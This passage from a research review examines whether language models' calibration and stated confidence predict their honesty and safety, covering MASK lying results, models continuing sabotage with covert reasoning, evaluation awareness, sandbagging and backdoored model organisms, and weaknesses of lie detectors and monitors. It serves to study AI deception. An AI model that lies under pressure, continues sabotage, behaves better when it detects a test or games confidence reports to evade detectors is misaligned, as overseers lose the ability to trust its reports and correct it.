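Here $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on test $j$, and $w_j$ is that test's weight. Across 26 chat models, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the twelve tests. It ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

Next they ran safety benchmarks on the same models and calculated Spearman correlations with the capabilities score. A Spearman correlation compares the order in which two measures rank the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them. They flipped signs where necessary so that a higher score always meant a safer model. TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, correlated with capability at 0.81. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of echoing the user's opinion, correlated at −0.67, so more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic.

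For calibration, they used accuracy on the test questions instead of the capabilities score. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. The result depended almost entirely on the formula used to measure calibration.

| Correlation with accuracy | Chat models | Base models (before chat training) | Image classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
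| Root-mean-square calibration error | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The Brier score contains the square of the root-mean-square calibration error, plus a second term. With $a(c)$ for the share of right answers among those given with confidence $c$:

$$\text{Brier}=E\bigl[(a(c)-c)^2\bigr]+E\bigl[a(c)\,(1-a(c))\bigr]$$

Two perfectly calibrated models can have very different Brier scores. If one model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time and gives every answer 90% confidence, the score's calibration term is zero for both. The other term is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the less accurate model and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the more accurate one, which therefore has a much better Brier score without being better calibrated. Ren and colleagues consider the Brier score fine for comparing calibration methods on one model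 but highly misleading for comparisons across models.

This matters for anyone looking for a link with conduct, because three correlations can't take just any values together. If $x$ and $y$ correlate with $z$ at $r_{xz}$ and $r_{yz}$, then their own correlation lies within

$$r_{xz}r_{yz}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}$$

If $z$ is capability, and we treat MMLU accuracy and the capabilities score as the same thing, which is only roughly right, then the Brier score would have to correlate with TruthfulQA at 0.60 or more, and with resistance to sycophancy at somewhere between −0.86 and −0.42. Calibration would look like a sign of honesty in the first case and a warning of sycophancy in the second, although both results would reflect capability.

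Root-mean-square calibration error avoids this problem because it is independent of accuracy, but that independence doesn't show whether it is related to conduct. A random number assigned to each model would also be independent of capability, and it would give no information about conduct. By the same arithmetic, the correlation between calibration error and resistance to sycophancy could be anywhere from −0.86 to 0.60. Ren and colleagues measured both calibration and sycophancy in chat models of the same generation, but they compared each with capability or accuracy, not with the other.

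The figure of 0.20 is also imprecise. With 26 models, the data are compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.55.

Another result is evidence against a simple link between calibration and harmful propensities. Root-mean-square calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models. Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests during chat training, so calibration got worse while at least one kind of conduct presumably improved.

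### Lying under pressure

TruthfulQA is a poor measure of honesty because a model can do well on it by knowing more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure honesty separately from knowledge. It has 1,500 examples, each built around a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

The researchers first ask the model about the claim three times in a neutral setting, adding two indirect questions for yes-or-no claims. If the answers agree, they count the shared answer as the model's belief. If not, they record that it has none. In a separate conversation, they give the model a reason to say something false. For example, a system prompt may privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something different. In that kind of scenario, the researchers treat those facts as the model's belief. A second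 language model then extracts the claim made in each reply, and a program compares the claims.

A statement is a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, even if the statement is true, and the belief is inaccurate if it contradicts the known answer, whether or not the model lies about it. The automatic procedure agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside the pressured role, whether it had lied, its replies matched the verdicts in 83.6% of the clear cases.

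Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), with honesty defined as the share of examples without a lie.

Part of the negative correlation comes from how lying is defined. A confused model with no stable belief can't contradict one, so it counts as not lying. The table below shows the results for six of the models. Its last column, calculated from the paper's figures, leaves out evasions and missing beliefs.

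| Model | Accurate | Honest | Lied | Honest share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 44% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1% | 27.7% | 33.4% | 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 64% |

The tiny Llama model is the most honest of the six by the official score, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most honest by the last column. A reader commenting on *The MASK Benchmark*, a LessWrong post about the paper, proposed scoring honesty against lying in this way because evasion is neither honest nor obviously dishonest. The researchers replied that they had run a similar check, which drops missing beliefs but keeps evasions, and that the negative correlation with computation weakened but remained. The correlation vanished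 when they instead gave each model ten chances to lie.

The 2025 data safely support the conclusion that larger models are not more honest, but the conclusion that they are less honest is shakier. The table also shows that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in honesty. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2 were about equally accurate, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often.

MASK does not report calibration, because it treats belief as all or nothing. A model that is 95% sure and one that is 65% sure could both pass the consistency check, and a later contradiction counts the same for both. MASK asks each question three times, which resembles a crude version of measuring confidence by agreement among samples, but it uses the answers only to decide which examples count. Adding a question about confidence to the neutral conversations would give a calibration score and a lying rate on the same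 claims, which is close to what an evaluator would want. Evaluators would be wise to calculate both with and without the examples where the model has no consistent belief, since a model that knows little has fewer opportunities to lie.

Scores have risen a lot since the paper. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, they range from 42.4% to 96.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scores 95.3%, OpenAI's o1-Pro 61.6% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 49.1%. A model's score can also depend on whether it uses extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.3% without it and 82.1% with it.

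These are percentages of examples without a lie, including evasions and missing beliefs, which make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, so a score of 96% doesn't mean that a model told the truth 96% of the time. Contributors also wrote the scenarios to elicit lies from particular older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which probably raises newer models' scores a little. Still, the rise fits the original interpretation of Ren and colleagues, who attributed high honesty scores more to design decisions and fine-tuning than to scale.

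### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

The largest comparison so far comes from researchers working with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 192 models through eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in all. They used the item response formula from the first section, treating a safe answer as the correct one, to estimate each model's "ability" on each benchmark. For the 134 models with complete data, they then asked how many underlying factors could explain the correlations among the eight abilities.

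One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The models could not be ranked on a single dimension of "safety".

They called the largest factor "refusal strictness." Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. A model could do well on the first two by refusing nearly everything.

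The second factor, truthfulness, combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, another set of harmful requests. The third, contextual harm, combines two benchmarks that also concern harmful or borderline requests. Refusal strictness correlates at 0.65 with contextual harm and at 0.01 with truthfulness.

None of the eight benchmarks scores a model's confidence, so where calibration would fall among the factors is a guess. A Brier score would probably load on the truthfulness factor, because both the Brier score and TruthfulQA rose with capability in the 2024 data. In that case, the Brier score would be nearly useless for predicting whether a model refuses harmful requests. Root-mean-square calibration error might form a fourth factor of its own. It could also load on refusal strictness if the training that makes a model cautious about requests also makes it cautious about factual claims, but there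 is no evidence for that here.

The name "truthfulness" is also weak evidence of what that factor measures. The factor oddly includes a test of harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries of statistical patterns, not validated constructs, and they can't clearly decide between two factors and three. All eight benchmarks consist of questions that a user might type. None tests for sabotage, reward hacking or scheming, so even a strong correlation between calibration and one of these factors wouldn't cover the most worrying propensities.

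Researchers could learn more with little extra work by asking the study's 134 models a few hundred factual questions, collecting a confidence for each answer, and correlating each model's ECE and AUROC with its scores on the three factors. If the models were independent, this test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.24 at the 5% significance level.

The main weakness, though, is that the models are not all independent. Of the 192 models, 36 are Qwen models from Alibaba, and many of those are variants of one another. If the 192 models provided only as much information as 30 unrelated ones, the smallest correlation that evaluators could reliably detect would be about 0.49.

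### Successive releases from one developer

Developers test each new model far more thoroughly than anyone could test 192 models, and they publish the results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's cards include results for both factual reliability and alignment tests on the same model, so readers can check whether the two sets of results changed together from one release to the next.

The factual measure isn't calibration in this report's sense. Anthropic counts right answers minus wrong answers on hard questions, with zero for declining to answer, and calls the result a net score. A higher net score doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's high net scores as "indicating better calibration than previous models". Like the Brier score, the net score depends both on how many questions a model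 can answer correctly and on how well it distinguishes those from the ones it can't. If one model answers only the 40 questions out of 100 that it can get right, it makes no errors and has a net score of 40. Another that answers all 100 and gets 75 right has a net score of 50, even though it never declines to answer.

That caveat also applies to the next table, which covers three releases. Each row compares two models using results from a single card, because the tests change from card to card.

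| New model and its comparison | Factual net score | Honesty under pressure | Alignment tests overall | Continues sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview against Opus 4.6 | Higher | Higher | Better | 7% against 3% |
| Mythos 5 against Mythos Preview | Higher on two tests, level on two | Lower | Slightly worse | 14% against 2% |
| Mythos 5.1 against Mythos 5 | Level | Lower | Better | No matching figure |

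The last column shows how often each model actively continued sabotage when outside testers placed it partway through a task in which an AI agent had already begun to undermine safety research. None of these models started such sabotage unprompted in the tests. The 7% for Mythos Preview comes from a late pre-release version (an earlier one continued in 12% of cases), and the 2% comes from a rerun on the released model. Comparing figures across rows would therefore be a mistake.

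In April 2026, most measures improved together, though the tendency to continue sabotage was an exception. Mythos Preview had the best net scores and was harder to pressure into lying. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside reading of the charts in the card, puts its MASK honesty at 95.4%, against 90.3% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had trained by essentially all available measures.

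This pattern did not hold two months later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 reports that the model had net scores at least as good as those of Mythos Preview, but lied more on MASK and continued sabotage far more often. Its reasoning and visible output disagreed in 69% of the cases where it continued sabotage. The UK AI Security Institute treats such disagreement as a sign of covert behavior.

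On this test, Mythos 5 was seven times as likely as its predecessor to continue sabotage. An evaluator who used the net score as a proxy for calibration, and calibration as a proxy for propensity, would have expected it to be at least as safe on these tests.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports a net score slightly below that of Mythos 5, but within the error bars. The model declined fewer questions and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its two measures of conduct moved in different directions. It was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, mostly because it went along with system prompts that asked for false statements it judged to be fairly harmless, but it did better than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated audit of misaligned behavior.

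The choice of factual measure can reverse the conclusion. Claude Opus 4.8, released before Mythos 5, more readily declined to answer. Its net scores were well below those of Mythos 5, but it gave fewer wrong answers on three of the four tests. It also lied less on MASK, took fewer destructive actions in coding tasks and continued sabotage in only 1% of cases. Opus 4.8 therefore combined better conduct with lower factual reliability if reliability is measured by net score, but with higher reliability if it is measured by wrong answers. The second result might suggest a general trait of caution.

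The next comparison contradicts that suspicion. Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview gave wrong answers at similar rates, but their rates of continued sabotage were 14% and 2%, respectively.

OpenAI's launch material for GPT-6 Astra doesn't include the data needed to add the model to the table. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the overview has no measure of calibration or factual hallucination to compare with that result. It also describes Astra as harder to monitor and able to underperform undetected when pushed to do so.

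### Few independent models, and models that notice tests

Three releases are a very small sample. If factual scores and conduct were unrelated and each rose or fell at random, they would still move together in all three steps one time in eight. The releases also aren't independent, because they come from one company, which probably reuses much of its data and many of its methods. Dozens of things also change at once between models.

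Training also targets both calibration and harmful propensities. Anthropic trains Claude to answer when it is confident and to decline when it isn't, and it also trains Claude not to deceive people. If the company put more effort into honesty for one release, that release might improve on both, even if the two tendencies were unconnected inside the model. An outside evaluator can't tell from comparing finished models whether the tendencies are connected or were only trained together. Finding out requires an experiment that trains one tendency and measures the other.

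Evaluation awareness is a more awkward problem because it affects conduct scores more than calibration scores. A model has little reason to change its answers when it recognizes a trivia test, but when it recognizes a sabotage test it may behave better than it would in real use. Its conduct score would then partly measure how well it spots tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's work on Mythos 5 shows how hard it is to rule out that a model has recognized a test. The testers used new methods to make their scenarios realistic, and the model never mentioned that it might be in a test during the unprompted sabotage evaluation. But when they showed it pairs of transcripts and asked which came from real use, it chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 72% for Mythos Preview. In a statement in Anthropic's system card for the model, the testers noted some evidence that models can recognize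 a test and act on that without saying so. They therefore couldn't be confident that good behavior in the test would carry over to deployment.

If awareness only added noise to the conduct scores, it would hide a real link. The standard formula for this multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between models:

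$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{calibration}}\,R_{\text{conduct}}}$$

In an invented example, the true correlation is 0.5, the calibration test has a reliability of 0.8 and the conduct test has a reliability of 0.3. The observed correlation would then be about 0.24, the smallest that a study of 134 fully independent models could reliably detect.

Test awareness could also create a spurious correlation across models. More capable models have better Brier scores and net scores, and if they are also better at spotting tests, they will look safer than they are. These scores would then correlate with measured safety even if calibration had no relation to how the models behave when nobody is testing them.

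Statistical checks offer a partial remedy. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and instructed them to behave with maximum caution, then looked for traces of this caution in their HarmBench answers. Models that were cautious only about one category of harm, or only after a trigger phrase, answered in an improbable pattern, failing easy items while passing hard ones. Their check caught at least 80% of these runs and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models.

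When the models were cautious about everything, the same check caught only 35% of runs, because a uniformly cautious model looks like an ordinary strict one. Comparing each model with an earlier estimate of its own behavior caught 84%. This comparison works only if the earlier estimate reflects how the model behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, and no such estimate exists for a model that has recognized every test since its first.

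## Experiments that ask models whether their false statements are true

Comparisons across models summarize each model with a few totals. Researchers can also examine single answers by asking a model how likely its own statement is to be true, even when the statement is a lie.

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) ran a detailed experiment of this kind in *Confidently Deceptive*. They first note that "confidence" can mean how likely a speaker thinks a claim is to be true, or how firmly the speaker would defend it. The two usually go together in a sincere speaker, but a liar may firmly defend a claim they think is false. For example, someone selling a car they know has a bad gearbox may insist that the car is sound.

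### Separate questions for belief and commitment

After each answer, the model rated it on two lists of ten categories. The list for reported belief runs from "almost certainly incorrect" to "almost certainly correct", and the list for commitment from "barely defensible" to "fully committed defense". Each category covers a tenth of the scale from 0 to 1 and scores as its midpoint, so the lowest possible rating is 0.05 and the highest 0.95. With $c$ for commitment and $b$ for belief, the gap between them is

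$$\Gamma=c-b$$

A positive gap means that the model gives its answer a higher rating for defensibility than for likelihood of being true. The prompt partly encourages this by stating that an answer can be highly defensible yet unlikely to be true, so which answers have gaps matters more than the fact that gaps exist.

The researchers used five system prompts. In the Neutral prompt, they asked the model to reason its way to an answer, and in the Persuasive prompt, they asked it to argue persuasively for the answer it believes correct. In the other three, they asked for a factually incorrect answer. The model had to state it plainly in Plain Falsehood, make it appear honest in Credible Falsehood, and make it appear both honest and maximally certain in Inflated Falsehood.

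The questions came from three benchmarks. ThoughtCrime supplied 100 ethical dilemmas with two options, such as which of two emergency patients to treat. DeceptionBench supplied 300 scenarios that give the model a motive to mislead, and MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure, supplied another 334. The main models were Qwen3-32B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7-Flash. Researchers can read the reasoning of all three.

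A monitor, GPT-5-Nano, then read each question, the model's reasoning, its answer and a reference answer. It labelled a response deceptive only if it found evidence of an attempt to mislead someone. Ordinary mistakes and openly unethical advice didn't count. When the monitor called a response deceptive, human annotators agreed 94% of the time, and the monitor caught 89% of the responses they called deceptive. Other AI judges agreed with the monitor less often, from 69.5% of responses for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 81.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.

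The researchers removed the two ratings from the answer before the monitor saw it, but they left the reasoning unedited. In one published example, GPT-OSS writes a blog post arguing that birds are surveillance drones, and its reasoning contains the category "Almost certainly incorrect". The monitor was told not to infer deception from low confidence alone, but the label and the belief rating still aren't fully independent.

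### Falsehoods on request

When models were prompted to give a falsehood, the monitor labelled 64% to 100% of their answers deceptive, depending on the model, benchmark and prompt. Average belief in those deceptive answers ranged from 0.05 to 0.115, while average commitment ranged from 0.21 to 0.85.

Commitment was highest when the prompt demanded maximum certainty. On ThoughtCrime, Qwen's commitment to its deceptive answers was 0.438 under Credible Falsehood and 0.850 under Inflated Falsehood, while its belief fell from 0.073 to 0.054. The wording of the instructions may explain this difference, which limits an otherwise encouraging result for evaluators, since it suggests that a prompt can raise a model's stated commitment without raising its truth rating. The required output format called the commitment field "Confidence" and the belief field "Truth Confidence", and the Inflated prompt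 asked for the highest "confidence category" the model could justify. A model that followed this literally would raise only its commitment.

It is also somewhat circular to tell a model to answer incorrectly and then ask whether its answer is correct, because a low rating might only reflect the instruction. To check, Asad and colleagues showed each model its own answer in a fresh conversation that contained the question but not the instruction. On ThoughtCrime, Qwen and GPT-OSS still gave their deceptive answers an average belief of 0.050 to 0.054. On DeceptionBench and MASK, the ratings usually rose, but only to between 0.07 and 0.27. The instruction therefore explains some, but not most, of the low belief.

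Asking in a fresh conversation made much more difference for responses that the monitor had not labelled deceptive, such as refusals. Qwen's average belief in these responses ranged from 0.06 to 0.57 under the falsehood prompts and from 0.47 to 0.94 in a fresh conversation. Evaluators who use truth ratings would do better to ask for them in a fresh conversation.

### Deception that nobody requested

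Evaluators care more about what a model does when nobody tells it to lie. With the Neutral prompt, the monitor labelled almost no answers on ThoughtCrime as deceptive. On DeceptionBench, it labelled 47% of Qwen's answers, 57% of GLM's and 11% of GPT-OSS's as deceptive. On MASK, the figures for the same three models were 27%, 22% and 8%.

The next table shows average belief under the Neutral prompt and how well low ratings identified the deceptive answers (an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance).

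| Model and benchmark | Deceptive answers rated | Belief in deceptive answers | Belief in other answers | AUROC, low belief | AUROC, low commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DeceptionBench | 117 | 0.348 | 0.808 | 0.884 | 0.732 |
| Qwen, MASK | 66 | 0.255 | 0.714 | 0.864 | 0.723 |
| GLM, DeceptionBench | 143 | 0.582 | 0.803 | 0.716 | 0.558 |
| GLM, MASK | 61 | 0.260 | 0.748 | 0.825 | 0.649 |
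| GPT-OSS, DeceptionBench | 27 | 0.780 | 0.757 | 0.600 | 0.504 |
| GPT-OSS, MASK | 24 | 0.667 | 0.804 | 0.677 | 0.543 |

In every row of the table, asking whether an answer was true worked better than asking whether it was defensible. The signal is useful but far from conclusive for Qwen and GLM. GPT-OSS produced few deceptive answers, and its ratings barely distinguished them from its other answers. A fourth model, DeepSeek-R1, behaved like Qwen on MASK, with an average belief of 0.212 in its deceptive answers and 0.836 in the others.

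These results count against the hope that accurate confidence and honest conduct come from a single disposition, because one response often contains both a deceptive answer and an accurate, low rating of that answer. The scenarios gave the models no reason to lie in the rating, which weakens the reply a defender of the link could make, that honest reporting survived wherever someone asked a direct question. A model would have a reason to lie in the rating if it had something to hide and knew an overseer would read it.

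It is also unclear whether the ratings detect deception or only falsehood. The monitor normally labels any answer that matches the reference as not deceptive, so the deceptive answers are mostly false and the comparison group includes the correct ones. The paper doesn't compare lies with honest mistakes, which would be a harder and more useful test.

Some DeceptionBench answers aren't claims. In one scenario the model must advertise a counterfeit luxury item, and Qwen proposes describing the item's luxurious look without naming a brand. It rates this plan 0.75 for commitment and 0.05 for being "factually correct". A sales plan can't really be factually correct, so the low rating may reflect something closer to disapproval. The MASK rows deserve more weight because most of those questions have a clear factual answer.

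The paper's abstract gives a much higher detection score, of up to 0.99. It comes from GPT-OSS on ThoughtCrime, with the answers to all five prompts pooled. GPT-OSS gave no deceptive answers to the 195 Neutral and Persuasive prompts that the monitor could judge, and only about 3 of its 290 answers to the falsehood prompts escaped the deceptive label. Suppose a "detector" never saw a belief rating and knew only whether the prompt had asked for a falsehood. Each deceptive answer would outrank 195 of the 198 non-deceptive ones and tie with the other 3:

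$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{195+0.5\times 3}{198}\approx 0.992$$

That equals the score for low belief, 0.992. The headline figure therefore doesn't show that belief ratings can separate deceptive from honest answers to the same prompt. For GPT-OSS, the figures that measure this are 0.600 and 0.677.

### Persuasive lies and a retrained model

Commitment is less useful than belief for detecting lies, but it may matter more to the people a model talks to. Asad and colleagues showed readers pairs of deceptive answers to the same question and asked which was more likely to influence their thinking. Readers, who did not see the ratings, chose the answer with the higher commitment in 37 of 47 comparisons (the paper reports 78%). With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 64% to 89%.

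Each pair also contained one answer from the ordinary Qwen and one from a retrained Qwen, so readers may have responded to other differences in how the two models write. In a separate task with 231 responses, commitment correlated at only 0.32 with how confident a response sounded to readers.

The researchers retrained Qwen on about 22,600 ethical dilemmas, each with the unethical option as the target answer. The examples contained no confidence ratings or instructions to deceive. Under the Neutral prompt, retraining raised average commitment by 0.098 on DeceptionBench and 0.106 on MASK. Average belief changed by 0.002 or less on both. On DeceptionBench questions that both versions answered deceptively, the share of answers in the top two commitment categories rose from 5% to 40%.

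The researchers then showed each version two of its own responses to the same question, one deceptive and one not, and asked which it would be more likely to produce. On ThoughtCrime, the ordinary Qwen chose the deceptive response 9% of the time and the retrained one 48%. On DeceptionBench, the figures were 31% and 74%. Yet the retrained model was at least as good at recognising deception. It called 95% to 99% of its deceptive responses deceptive, compared with 88% to 95% for the ordinary model.

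These are the model's predictions about its own behavior, which may not match what it does. But if they are roughly right, training greatly changed a harmful propensity while barely changing average belief under the Neutral prompt. An evaluator who tracked only that average would have missed the change. Asking about individual answers would still have given a useful signal, since on DeceptionBench, in fresh conversations, the retrained model's average belief was 0.349 for its deceptive answers and 0.798 for the others.

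### False answers that training installed

Belief ratings did worse on models that other researchers had trained to give false answers. These models have backdoors, meaning that an otherwise irrelevant trigger in the prompt changes their behavior. They answer yes-or-no questions correctly unless the user's message contains a female first name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. When it does, they tend to give the wrong answer, even though nothing in the prompt asks them to lie.

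Asad and colleagues tried twelve of these models and kept the six that gave usable ratings and were at least 90% accurate without the trigger and at most 60% accurate with it. The AUROC in the table measures how well low belief separated false answers given with the trigger from correct answers given without it.

| Model | Trigger | Wrong with trigger | Belief in false answers | AUROC, low belief |
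|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Name | 49% | 0.844 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Time | 80% | 0.604 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Greeting | 73% | 0.548 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Time | 97% | 0.575 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Name | 94% | 0.866 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Greeting | 60% | 0.448 | 0.85 |

The Qwen model with the name trigger is the only one on which an evaluator would do no better than chance at telling false answers from correct ones. Its belief in correct answers was 0.889, almost the same as its belief in false ones. Commitment and token probabilities didn't separate the two either, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.45.

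The averages near 0.55 combine high and low ratings. The Llama model with the greeting trigger put 47% of its false answers in the top two belief categories, so the rest must have averaged below 0.3 for the overall average to be 0.548. The model rated some of its false answers as almost certainly right and others as probably wrong, although the same training had produced them all.

In MASK's sense, a lie contradicts the speaker's own belief. False answers given on request or under pressure fit that description, because the model rates them as false. When a backdoored model rates its false answer 0.87, the rating gives no sign of such a contradiction, and the researchers say that these models behave as though they believe what they were trained to say.

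A high rating may not show that the model believes its false answer. The Qwen model with the name trigger answers 97% of questions correctly when the trigger is absent, so the training didn't erase the right answers. The name changes both the answer and the model's rating of it. The model's beliefs may depend on the name, or it may give the false answer by reflex and then rate it highly to stay consistent. A high rating is compatible with both explanations, and a deliberate liar would also give one to protect the lie.

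An evaluator might avoid this problem by asking about the claim without the rest of the user's message. That would probably work for these models, since they are accurate without the trigger. But the evaluator would have to remove the trigger without knowing what it is.

### Confident fabrications

In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) report nearly the opposite of the Qwen and GLM results. They asked small models from the OLMo, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families how confident they were in their answers. Confidence was moderate on facts the models got right and highest on plausible fabrications, such as an account of a syndrome that doesn't exist. The AUROC for picking out right answers was between 0.28 and 0.36, which is worse than guessing, so a user would have done better to distrust the most confident answers.

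The two studies mostly test different kinds of false statement. In the MASK questions about known facts, a model usually has the right answer available but gives a different one. Half of Mason and Anand's 200 test questions have no right answer that a model could know, because they concern things such as invented people, fictional diseases and future events. A model that makes up symptoms for an invented disease may have no assessment that contradicts them. Asking a model whether its answer is true can expose only falsehoods that the model recognises as false.

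The wording of the question differs too. "How confident are you in this answer?" doesn't distinguish believing an answer from being committed to it, so some models may have rated how well they could defend a fluent answer they had made up. This ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen and GLM reported less commitment to their deceptive answers than to their other answers when nobody had asked them to say something false.

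Refusals could also account for part of the inversion. In their main experiment, Mason and Anand count declining an unanswerable question as correct, and the models were right 75.8% of the time overall. Half the questions were unanswerable, so at least a quarter of all responses must have been correct refusals. If a model says that it doesn't know and then reports low confidence, this scoring counts the response as a correct answer with low confidence, which lowers the AUROC. The paper gives no exact protocol or breakdown for the self-report result, so the size of this effect is unclear. It would be wrong to generalise from the self-report result to strong models on ordinary questions, where GPT-5.2's stated confidence was a useful signal.

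Mason and Anand also argue that nobody who sees only a model's text can verify its honesty. Suppose a user asks what a Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study of mitochondrial decay concluded. The study may or may not exist, and a model that can't check will respond with the same probabilities either way. Honesty, as they define it, requires the model to answer correctly with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if the study exists, and to decline with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ if it doesn't. No model can do both when $\epsilon$ is below one half, because the two probabilities would add up to more than 1:

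$$2(1-\epsilon)>1$$

A second proof extends this to training. If a supervisor lacks the resources to check whether the study exists, the same fabrication earns the same reward in both cases, so training on that reward can't make the model treat them differently.

The first proof is valid, but its definition of honesty allows only an answer or a refusal. A model could also say there is a 50% chance that the study exists, and that estimate might be perfectly calibrated. The proof limits what a model can do about facts it has no access to, but it doesn't rule out catching a model that misstates something it knows.

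As an alternative to self-reports, the paper measures entropy, which is how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.757 across the four models. Checking the 30% of responses that were most suspicious by entropy raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%, compared with 87.6% when responses were selected by length. Entropy is misleading for citations because models invent them fluently, and the paper's figure captions contradict each other about whether fabrications have higher or lower entropy. Token probabilities also had mixed results in *Confidently Deceptive*. They were weaker than belief ratings for Qwen and GLM when nobody requested a lie, but reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the Gemma model with the time trigger.

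### From prompted lies to trained ones

A model with a harmful propensity would probably have acquired it in training, so a lie detector that works only on prompted lies is of limited use. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tested four detectors on both prompted lies and lies learned in training. None uses stated confidence. One is a second language model that reads the first model's reasoning and answer. Two are probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. The fourth checks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's replies to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, asked after a suspected lie.

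The prompted lies came from system prompts that induced models to lie about trivia they had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For the trained lies, the researchers built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models. Some secretly assume the user is a particular gender, female or male, but deny knowing it. Others deliberately underperform on maths questions in English and deny doing so.

The researchers checked that these models were lying. They note that a model trained to say the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. They kept only conversations in which the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief, and tested whether the belief carried over to new tasks, such as a French translation in which the grammar depends on the user's gender. The gender models built on the newer Qwen acted on the intended belief in 78% of such cases. The researchers also surveyed seven existing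 families of model organisms and found limited evidence of comparable beliefs, so it is uncertain whether those models are lying, as it is for the backdoored models.

The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
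|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Both probes still ranked lies above honest answers 75% of the time. But the probe on the answer had a balanced accuracy near chance, because the researchers had used ordinary conversations to set its alarm threshold, which no longer suited the trained models. An evaluator with labelled examples of the lies could reset the threshold, but an evaluator looking for an unknown propensity has no such examples.

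The language model that read the reasoning did best on trained lies, at 0.82. It had an advantage because the researchers had selected conversations in which the reasoning revealed the belief.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other tools. Belief ratings could fail in the same way. A model trained to deny knowing the user's gender might also rate its denial as almost certainly true. Asking these 13 models for belief ratings would be an easy way to test this.

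Even without such training, a model's stated confidence is easy to change. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that small changes to a prompt, such as typos and synonyms, could lower average confidence by up to 30% and often changed the answer. They tested mostly older models and searched for the most damaging changes, so ordinary rewording should have less effect. If an evaluator treated low confidence as a sign of lying, lowered confidence would cause honest answers to be flagged as lies. To hide a lie from that evaluator, a model would need to raise its stated confidence instead.

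### One suspect answer or an average

A belief rating can be evidence about the answer it accompanies even when the average over many answers is uninformative or misleading about deception. For example, three hypothetical models might each give 1,000 answers and get 810 right.

The first model never lies but is overconfident, with an ECE of 0.09. It gives every answer 90% confidence, so its AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones is 0.5.

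The second model gives 900 sincere answers, rates them 90% and gets 810 right. The other 100 answers are lies, all false, which it rates 5%. Its ECE is

$$0.9\times|0.90-0.90|+0.1\times|0-0.05|=0.005$$

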